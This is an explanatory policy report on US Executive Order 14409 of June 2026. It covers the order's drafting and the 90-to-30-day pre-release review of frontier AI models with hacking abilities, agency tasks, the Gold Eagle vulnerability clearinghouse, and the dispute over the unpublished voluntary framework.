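# Executive Order 14409 and the voluntary US framework for reviewing frontier AI models before release

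## Why the order was written and how its terms changed in drafting

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gives tasks to federal agencies, not to companies, and is not a law passed by Congress. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer that takes part lets the government examine a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government choose together to receive it early. Most of the other provisions concern defending computer networks and repairing software flaws. The White House's fact sheet, *President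 Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the whole order as a measure for cybersecurity and American leadership in AI.

Five federal bodies matter to the story:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity within the Department of War, the order's name for the Department of Defense. Its director decides which models the order covers.
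- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, looks after the defence of civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is the White House's own cybersecurity office, under Sean Cairncross.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the Commerce Department. It sits inside the department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
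- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in Commerce, administers export controls. The order gives it no task, but export controls, unlike the order, bind companies.

### Federal testing before the order

The government had access to unreleased AI models well before June 2026. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, set reporting requirements for developers. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* summarizes these as safety evaluations and reports on models with potential military uses. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, finds some of the tasks in Biden's and Trump's orders similar but describes a shift in focus from safety in a broad sense, including whether a model's conduct fits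 human values, to security, mostly against cyberattacks.

The method for singling out models also changed. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm Jenner & Block, points out that federal policy used to rely on compute thresholds, which are based on how much calculation went into training a model. The 2026 order instead calls for a test of what the model can do.

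Testing continued after Biden's order was revoked, under agreements between the government and individual companies. NIST reached the first of these, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

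CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, and on May 5, 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide a version with its safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the model is able to do, including things it would normally refuse to do. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow work in classified settings.

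A month before Trump signed the order, five of the leading developers were already voluntarily showing the government their models. This was later used as an argument against having an order. But the order would add a set review period and a government role in choosing a model's first users, neither of which CAISI had announced. There was also some doubt about whether CAISI was the right tester. In *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) wrote for Fortune that CAISI's staff did not necessarily have access to classified information or the offensive expertise found in the national security agencies. The classified testing that NIST describes addresses the concern about access, but not the one about expertise.

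The May 5 announcement was soon removed. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters on May 11 that the link led to an error page and later to CAISI's general site. Spokespeople for the Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to her. The reason for the removal is unconfirmed. The only published explanation comes from a single unnamed person in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, who says that CAISI had orders to take the page down while the White House worked out its own plan.

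### Claude Mythos Preview and the change of course

The administration showed little sign in its first year of wanting the government to review AI models. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes its policy as "innovation first", citing the revocation of Biden's order, an AI Action Plan in July 2025 and an executive order that December. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Cybersecurity was not an early priority either. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* reports that Trump had significantly cut CISA's funding and staff.

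Then, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company had used the model for a few weeks to look for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers do not know about and so have not fixed. Anthropic reported finding thousands, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system. A defender who finds such a flaw can fix it, but an attacker who finds it first can use it to break in by a route that nobody is monitoring.

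This was hard to treat as one company's problem because of where the ability came from. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose strength in cybersecurity followed directly from its skill at coding, because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its flaws. If that is right, every developer building a better coding model is also building a better hacking tool, intentionally or not. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was soon consistent with this. Kahn reported that it was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

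Anthropic gave only a small group of technology companies and financial institutions access to the model, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street firms to an urgent meeting about the model, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). The NSA began using Mythos, and other officials pressed for wider use in federal agencies. But when Anthropic proposed extending access to several dozen more organisations, the White House refused on security grounds, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

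Although the administration disliked licensing, it was deciding who could have one company's model, under no published rule, while applying no such scrutiny to OpenAI's nearly equal one. Kahn called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process". The administration also had bad relations with the company, Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it insisted on limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance instead of letting the military use its models for any lawful purpose.

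Trump also faced pressure from his own supporters. In May, more than 60 of his allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed an open letter asking him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. A Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters found that 79% favoured government testing and 87% favoured a power to block models that threaten national security. The institute is an AI safety group and hardly neutral, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, such wide margins suggest that a testing scheme carried little risk with the Republican base, and the resistance came from elsewhere.

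### The drafts of May 2026

News of an order first came out on May 4, when the New York Times reported that Trump was considering a working group of executives and officials to look at oversight of new models. Reuters's *White House considers government reviews for AI models, NYT reports* (2026) says a White House official would neither confirm nor deny the report. Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) adds that, according to the Times, officials had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of the plans the week before.

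The first on-the-record comment came on May 6 from Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council. He said officials were studying a process by which future models would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, so his comparison implied a licence. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

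Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing. Citing two unnamed people, Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in the Washington Post article *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* that the administration was sharply split over giving the intelligence agencies a larger role. ONCD had proposed a big evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, and Commerce officials opposed it, according to a Post passage reproduced on the news page of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Much of the industry leaned towards Commerce. Companies widely saw CAISI, with its technical staff and existing agreements, as their natural point of contact, according to a CNN story carried by the television station KEYT. Neither side got everything it wanted. The final text has the NSA's director decide which models are covered, and it doesn't mention CAISI or the Director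 of National Intelligence.

ONCD briefed companies on the plan on Tuesday, May 19. The Information, citing people familiar with the meeting, reported that attendees included OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI developer Reflection AI, along with cloud providers, chip companies, cybersecurity firms and banks. It also reported that developers would share models up to 90 days before public release. As the news spread, accounts of the details became less consistent. Axios wrote of "at least" 90 days. Srivastava (2026), summarising the report for Reuters in *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review*, described a voluntary framework under which developers "would be required" to notify the government, which is close to a contradiction.

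Politico obtained a copy of the draft, which Cai (2026) made public on May 22 in *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order*. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces it in full. The draft set a period of "up to 90 days" before a model's release to trusted partners, not before its release to the public. Participation was voluntary, and a clause barred reading the section as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

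### The cancelled signing

Trump was due to sign this text at the White House on Thursday, May 21, with technology executives attending. Some of them were already on their way when he called off the signing. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. "I really thought that could have been a blocker." He did not name the aspects or ask for any particular change.

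Everything beyond that comes from anonymous sources, who do not all agree. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cited four people with knowledge of the matter, some of whom said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. That may well be true, but it explains the change of date better than the changes to the text. The other explanation is lobbying. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported that Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks talked the White House out of the signing, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that all three had spoken with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. One of its sources said the president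 "just hates regulation".

Sacks's role is the best documented of the three. He had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until late March and still attended briefings on the order that week, where he reportedly said he would not oppose it. A senior White House official told Politico afterwards that he had raised concerns about it. The evidence for Musk's role is weaker. He publicly disputed having pressed the administration to shelve the order, as PYMNTS noted, and his company had agreed to CAISI's pre-release tests only two weeks earlier. The industry was also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, went further than the draft, telling reporters that the company had called for some version of CAISI's testing to become "sort of a required thing at a national level".

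According to press accounts, most of them drawing on Politico, Sacks argued that the order was unnecessary because companies were already cooperating, and that a federal review would slow down new models and help China. He also reportedly argued that a voluntary scheme could become compulsory, either in practice, because no developer would dare to release a model while officials were still looking at it, or in law, because a later administration could rewrite the terms.

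The last of these is the most serious, and the draft answered only part of it. Lawfare observed that the drafters had foreseen the charge of back-door licensing and had written the disclaimer to meet it. The disclaimer settles what this order authorises, but it cannot control what companies will feel obliged to do or bind the next president, who could revoke the order as Trump revoked Biden's. A future president who wanted mandatory review could try for it even without a voluntary scheme, but the scheme would supply a benchmark, a list of covered models and officials accustomed to the work. People who favour mandatory review would see that as an advantage of the order.

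An industry source raised more practical complaints with Axios. The source asked why the Treasury should lead the work on finding and repairing software flaws when CISA and NIST normally did it, and whether a company that had given the US government access to its model for up to 90 days could still let allied governments test it.

### From 90 days to 30

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order within two weeks, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which gives the fullest account and relies on unnamed officials and others familiar with the talks. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that their models were getting more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. Officials worked through the weekend, senior staff met on Monday, June 1, with Sacks on the phone, and Trump approved the order that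 night. Aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, and he signed it that day. Gold's CNN report, *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) also describe the Monday discussions, using their own sources, so that part of the account is fairly solid.

Anthropic's release plans also made time short. Gold mentions that in the last week of May the company announced it would release Mythos to all its customers "in the coming weeks", so the model that had prompted the effort would soon be in general use, with or without a framework. None of these accounts gives this as the cause of Trump's change of mind.

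Most of the terms that Axios attributed to the objectors were already in the May draft. Axios described the signed order as a narrowed version of one with "stricter requirements", and credited Sacks with the 30-day period, the voluntary framework and the limit to advanced models. Its source said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, also pushed for the clause against licensing. The May draft was already voluntary and limited to covered frontier models, and it contained the same clause against licensing, word for word. If Sacks and Baasch won those points, they won them before May 21. They may have had to defend them afterwards, since the same source mentioned people who wanted the framework to be mandatory.

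The main change between the draft and the signed order was to the review period, which went from "up to 90 days" to "up to 30 days". The draft also had the agencies consult the director of NIST, while the signed order has them consult the Secretary of Commerce through that director, which gives Commerce no new task. The remaining edits are stylistic, such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government". LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* similarly says that the signed order "virtually mirrors" the earlier one apart from the review period. The Treasury kept the role that had puzzled the industry source. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes this to worry about the banks and to Bessent's dealings with the developers since the spring.

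The origin of the 30-day figure is less clear. Multiple industry sources told Gold that many companies wanted a shorter review because models develop so fast, and EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* cites Politico for the argument that the longer period would delay product releases. The more specific claim that companies had asked for 14 days has weaker support. SC Media's *Trump executive order on AI calls for voluntary 30-day review period* says only that they "reportedly" did, and Stocktwits' *Trump Signs Executive Order For Early Government Access To Advanced AI Models* attributes the claim to a Politico report from May. If the figure is right, 30 days looks like an ordinary compromise, much closer to the companies' number than to the government's. WIRED's sources say only that Trump felt there was enough industry support for 30.

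Nobody seems to have publicly justified either number by how long the tests take. After the signing, Klaas Meinke of the security company Hadrian told SC Media that 30 days was enough, because the dangers fall into known categories and evaluations are fairly straightforward once a framework exists. The Congressional Research Service was less sure and said one way the scheme could fail was if the review was too short to find the risks.

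The companies that commented on June 2 welcomed the order. Anthropic called it "an important step", Lehane called it "an important step forward", and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, used nearly the same words. Observers disagreed about its significance. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw a fundamental change from a hands-off policy, while CSIS took the order as proof that the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and think regulation slows it down, were still in charge. The drafting history partly supports both views. The accelerationists stopped a signing and cut the review period by two thirds, but the order was still issued. The White House, which had scrapped Biden's reporting duties on its first day, now had its own procedure for reviewing models before release.

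## What the order directs, agency by agency

Of the order's five sections, only section 3 covers the pre-release review of frontier models. Section 1 states the policy, section 2 deals with defending computer networks, section 4 deals with prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and section 5 contains standard legal terms. The Federal Register text gives most tasks a deadline of 30 or 60 days after June 2 (July 2 or August 1).

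| Section | Task | Responsible body | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Prioritize the defence of national security systems, such as intelligence and military command networks | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 |
| 2(b) | Prioritize the defence of the Department of War's systems | Secretary of War | July 2 |
| 2(c) | Issue directives to civilian agencies, expand AI-based defensive tools and widen access to them | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | July 2 |
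| 2(d) | Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Secretary of the Treasury, consulting ONCD, the NSA and CISA | July 2 |
| 2(e) | Check whether existing grant programmes can fund AI vulnerability detection | Office of Management and Budget, with ONCD and CISA | July 2 |
| 2(f) | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 |
| 3(a) | Develop classified benchmarking, the secret tests of a model's hacking ability, and set the threshold for coverage | Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly; the NSA's director decides what is covered | August 1 |
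| 3(b) | Design the voluntary framework with developers | Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly | August 1 |
| 4 | Prioritize prosecutions for AI-aided intrusion | Attorney General | None |

Outsiders can check only some of these deadlines. The White House announced the clearinghouse on July 14, twelve days late, but described it as already running, so the Treasury may have formed it on time. CISA issued a binding directive after the order, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. It is less clear whether the August 1 tasks were finished on time. *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Faegre Drinker, says the benchmark "appeared to slip". The White House later said that the framework was finished on schedule, but that is a separate task, and because the tests are secret the public would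 not necessarily learn when they were ready. It is also unclear whether the budget office found any grant money or the personnel office met its date. Officials could hardly miss the deadlines for the first two tasks in the table, which ask them only to "prioritize" defence by taking "appropriate and expeditious action".

### Three agencies share the work and one official decides

A single sentence in section 3 assigns both the benchmarking and the framework to the same three officials: the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War (through the NSA's director), and the Secretary of Homeland Security (through CISA's director). The order makes none of them the lead, and they must consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science and technology adviser, and the Secretary of Commerce (through the director of NIST). Summaries of the section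 tend to give each job to one lead agency. The Congressional Research Service, for instance, lists the NSA first for the benchmarking and leaves out the Treasury, then lists the Treasury first for the framework.

The NSA's director alone decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others from the Department of War. Neither the Treasury nor Commerce is on the list of those to be consulted, so although the Treasury helps to build the test and design the framework, it has no formal say in which models are covered.

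Giving the decision to the NSA partly answers the complaint that civilian testers lack offensive hacking expertise. It also narrows the review's focus. Axios took the choice of agencies and the lack of requirements for developers as a sign that the policy focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than broader AI safety.

### The missing testing centre

The order never names CAISI, despite the centre's testing record. The centre can take part only indirectly, through its parent agency, NIST, whose director is the channel for consulting the Commerce Department.

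Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne and a former Obama administration lawyer, told Axios that "CAISI's absence is hard to ignore." She expected people to ask whether the White House was reducing the centre's role or redefining it. A Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions about it, and Liz Huston, a White House spokesperson, replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, worried more broadly that implementation could diverge from policy, partly because skilled people had left the government and partly because the administration changes course quickly when the president's views shift.

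The order doesn't settle Cohen's question. It doesn't change CAISI's agreements with developers, and it lets the three agencies work with "other agencies, as appropriate", so they can bring in CAISI's staff but don't have to. The Congressional Research Service also found it unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark, and with what resources. It is odd that the order assigns no role to CAISI, which has years of testing experience.

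### Defending networks and prosecuting intruders

CISA has the largest share of the cyber-defence work. Its main tool is the Binding Operational Directive, an order that civilian federal agencies must follow and that generally does not apply to companies. In the directive it issued after June 2, CISA told agencies to prioritize flaws by how exploitable and risky they are, according to Wiley Rein's alert. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, a practitioner named Krell pointed out that CISA's catalogue of flaws already under attack had over 1,600 entries with mandatory deadlines, and that agencies were missing those deadlines.

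The order also directs CISA to make defensive tools easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators of critical infrastructure. Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which seldom have much security staff. The tools may include covered frontier models, which the government regards as the most dangerous, "where appropriate". The order does not require developers to supply these models or set aside money to pay for them, and CISA is poorly equipped to fill the gap. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share intelligence on attacks, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that CISA had been sending out fewer alerts because of lower staffing and budgets.

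The hiring provision works through the US Tech Force, a federal programme for recruiting technologists. The grant provision calls only for a review of whether existing programmes could fund applicants who are developing AI tools for finding flaws, and it creates no new grants.

Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud when someone uses AI to get into a computer illegally. This directive expressly covers sending AI agents to take data that is later used for a crime. The section creates no new crimes. It also sets no deadline or target, so it is difficult to tell whether prosecutors have changed anything.

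### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse in section 2(d) is the order's most concrete and publicly visible result. It addresses a problem that Mythos and similar models made much worse. AI tools now find software flaws faster than people can check and repair them. Open-source developers, many of them volunteers whose code runs inside critical systems, complain of a flood of AI-generated reports, some surprisingly accurate and others worthless. Several teams may also be scanning the same program while nobody looks at another.

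The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War launched the clearinghouse with the White House (2026) on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it and the others support it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Reports arrive through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs. From the launch briefing and the institute's later explanation, a flaw is supposed to travel as follows:

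1. Someone finds the flaw, often with an AI model, and reports it through VINCE. Anyone may do so. The clearinghouse is also meant to coordinate the scanning itself, so that participants do not search the same code twice.
2. Software removes duplicate reports, checks that the flaw is real and ranks it by urgency.
3. The report goes to the CERT Coordination Center, a team at the institute that handles "coordinated disclosure". It tells the software's maker privately and holds back the details while the maker prepares a fix.
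4. Engineers from industry and government work on the most urgent fixes.
5. Federal agencies and infrastructure operators receive the patch, or advice on limiting the danger if they cannot install it.

At the launch, administrators were still building the last step, a way to distribute information about flaws without leaking it, a senior White House official told reporters. Participation is voluntary, and the government has not said who takes part. Anthropic has said it would participate, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed in a lawsuit to obtain the records, adds that the White House did not disclose the terms of participation or the legal authority for the clearinghouse.

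A month later, in a fact sheet of August 14, CISA described Gold Eagle more narrowly, as "a software capability" for taking in, validating and deduplicating reports of vulnerabilities found with AI. Faegre Drinker concluded that the administration had "substantially scaled back" the programme from a broad coordination system to a sorting layer that feeds VINCE. Consistent with that conclusion, CISA tells people with ordinary vulnerability reports to keep using VINCE.

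That conclusion may be a little strong. VINCE was the intake platform from the start, and the fact sheet came from CISA, which had reason to describe its own part of the work. Wiley Rein's September alert still lists faster delivery of validated information to vendors and operators among Gold Eagle's functions. But CISA's short description dropped the coordination of scanning, which the order explicitly directs, and the joint team of engineers. Without both, Gold Eagle adds little to VINCE beyond the capacity to process more reports.

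Security specialists doubted that even the smaller version could handle the workload. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that the CERT Coordination Center could not afford enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months for a human to read them. She also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers, who could hit "the bug jackpot all in one place". The Congressional Research Service had raised a similar concern in July about concentrating sensitive data in federal systems.

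The choice of the Treasury drew complaints, as it had in May. Moussouris said the department had neither the mission nor the relationships this work depends on. Alex Stamos, security chief of the company Corridor, wanted the government to restaff CISA, which Congress had already given the job. He also thought the private sector was doing well enough on its own. By July the Linux Foundation had set up Akrites and the security company Chainguard had set up Athena, both programmes for open-source software. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argued against any state-managed clearinghouse and for decentralised disclosure under shared norms, with Project Glasswing as its example.

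Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, was less dismissive, though he runs one of the competing efforts. He expected most people to keep reporting flaws to the software's maker first and to use the government's channel for problems that need national coordination. He thought checking whether reports are genuine had become less urgent, because organisations using Mythos and similar models had got better at it. He saw an important role for government in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Federal agencies know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so they can advise an operator on what to fix first.

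This seems the most promising use for a small programme, but it does not address the slowest part of the process, which is installing the patches. Attackers can now turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within minutes, while the security firm Mandiant reported in March that patches lagged behind attacks by an average of seven days. As Krell put it, coordination "does not create the engineers" or the maintenance time needed to install them.

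### The 2015 information-sharing law

Gold Eagle also depends on a statute that Congress has repeatedly let lapse. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share data on cyber threats with the government or one another. It also protects them from antitrust claims for working together and keeps regulators from using what they share against them. These protections matter to a company's lawyers because reporting a flaw in a widely used product may mean admitting that the company's own systems are exposed. At the Gold Eagle launch, a senior White House official told reporters that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

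The law's original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025. Congress let it lapse, revived it about six weeks later, and has since relied on short extensions, with a second lapse between them. In February 2026 it moved the expiry to September 30 of that year. DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported that a stopgap funding bill then pushed the date to December 11. On November 23, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) gave the same date.

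A longer renewal has support in both parties and from the administration. The House put a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defence bill, and 35 business groups asked the negotiators on November 1 to keep it, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The Senate's version does not include one. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican who chairs the committee responsible, will not accept a long renewal unless it comes with limits on government pressure over speech on social media. He objects to the agency CISA's contacts with social media companies under Biden, a complaint that has little to do with sharing data on threats. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of conflating the two issues.

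A lapse would probably not shut Gold Eagle down. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in information sharing while the law was kept alive by short extensions. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more, and a new clearinghouse needs those organisations. Wiley Rein suggests in its alert that contract terms could replace some of the protection, though companies would have to negotiate them. Renewing the law in its present form might not be enough either. It does not mention AI, and Protect Democracy calls its application to AI-assisted sharing an open question. Daniel thought the law's definitions could already cover much of what AI requires, but he still wanted Congress to add terms for newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model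 on its answers.

### The companion memorandum

Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which concerns the government's own use of AI in national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the military and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff. The systems they adopt must be reliable, controllable, and operate within the law.

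Section 1 of the order promises to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but the later sections give no agency the specific job of helping AI companies guard against foreign spies. NSPM-11 assigns that job to the heads of the defence and energy departments, the director of the NSA (acting through its AI Security Center) and the Director of National Intelligence, whom the order leaves out. They are to help industry secure its data centres and advanced AI technology, which could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support.

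Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models warrant early examination, and under the memorandum, NSA staff are among the people who should have the best models to work with. A developer that hands over an unreleased model is therefore dealing with a possible customer as well as an examiner. The order addresses some of this difficulty by calling for confidentiality terms and limits on use.

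### No new money and no definition

The order provides no new money. Agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning with funds that Congress has already granted or may grant later. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked for clearinghouse funding for the 2027 fiscal year. CRS also could not tell how the government would pay for the expanded services to states and local authorities. The White House presented this as thrift, saying that Gold Eagle used "existing authorities and resources". In practice, staff must fit the new tasks around their existing work, and CISA has fewer staff than before.

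The other gap the Congressional Research Service identified was that the order defines its central term, "covered frontier model," only by a procedure. The three agencies test for advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold, and the NSA's director applies it. So on June 2 no company could tell from the order whether its next model would be covered, and Congress could not tell how many models the government intended to examine. The agencies had until August 1 to work that out. There is a case for leaving a numerical threshold out of the order, since a fixed one would soon be out of date and a published one might help developers aim just below it.

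## The finished framework and the dispute over its unpublished text

The agencies appear to have finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. On Monday, August 3, an unnamed White House official said it was "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official confirmed this the same day in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* but gave no details of the contents. The government provided firmer evidence on October 30 when, in response to a lawsuit, it listed a seven-page Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31.

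It is less certain that this text was final. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) later reported that the industry had sent back proposed changes and that the White House then presented a final copy. But Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) said on August 4 that companies had reviewed a "current draft" and that it was unclear whether the work was finished. Some sources in Mitchell's *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) called it an evolving framework that would change with the technology. These accounts could all be true if officials finished a first version and meant to keep revising it. In that case, the July 31 text may no longer be the version in use.

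### The briefing of August 4

The White House showed the framework to companies on Tuesday, August 4. Together, press accounts list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as attending that day. Forlini adds "a variety of smaller companies", while a source for Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, said that only a handful of firms attended. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* refers to several staff-level meetings, so the two accounts could describe different sessions. None of these accounts names an excluded company, but all report that uninvited firms learned nothing about the contents.

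Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so attendees from the invited companies have had to rely on memory. More than a month later, Axios' sources still could not say how a developer should approach the government, who would review its model, or exactly what counts as a covered frontier model. Some of the people Mitchell spoke to complained of a lack of guidance.

Reports also differ on whether the companies accepted the framework that day or only looked at it. Nolan wrote that those present "agreed to the proposed arrangement". Forlini, also writing for Fortune, described a review by companies that "may choose to participate", and Axios, Semafor and Mitchell described a briefing or a preview. Nolan did not name any company that committed or mention a signed document, so it is safer to say that the companies "reviewed" the framework. Some may still have agreed verbally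 that day, which might be enough for a voluntary scheme.

### The decision not to publish

Officials told the companies at the briefing that the text would stay private, according to Semafor. They also said they would hold a public event later in August to promote it. On September 10, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

Section 3(b) of the order neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it. Section 3(a) does classify the threshold for coverage and the benchmarking, and the government shares the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Axios reported on August 3 that policymakers and other observers had expected to see at least some details of the framework. The White House official it quoted did not claim that the law prevented this, saying only, "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn't mean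 we are going to broadcast them."

That fairly describes how government normally works, since agencies hold many unclassified records that they never publish. But anyone can request such records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency must release them unless one of the law's exemptions applies. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must still release any other part it can separate.

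### The freedom-of-information case

At least two parties quickly requested information about the framework. Sam Hammond, AI policy director at the Foundation for American Innovation, had filed a request by August 5. On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that describes its purpose as keeping the United States from sliding towards authoritarian rule, filed the request that led to the lawsuit. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) went to ONCD, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), BIS and the Treasury. It sought the text of the framework, the names of the companies taking part or considered for it, the legal authority behind it, and the equivalent records for Gold Eagle. Protect Democracy did not send a request to the NSA or CISA, which share responsibility for the framework with the Treasury.

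Protect Democracy asked for expedited processing. The law grants this when the requester is an organisation that mainly disseminates information and the public urgently needs to know about government activity. ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. OSTP said the request had to be sent another way, so Protect Democracy sent it again. BIS and the Treasury did not answer within the ten days allowed for deciding whether to expedite the request.

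On September 1, Protect Democracy sued all four in the federal district court in Washington. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks only for the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture" and disclaims any interest in the classified benchmarks and thresholds. The group also sought a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before a case is decided. Its draft order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would have required the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and produce the records by September 30.

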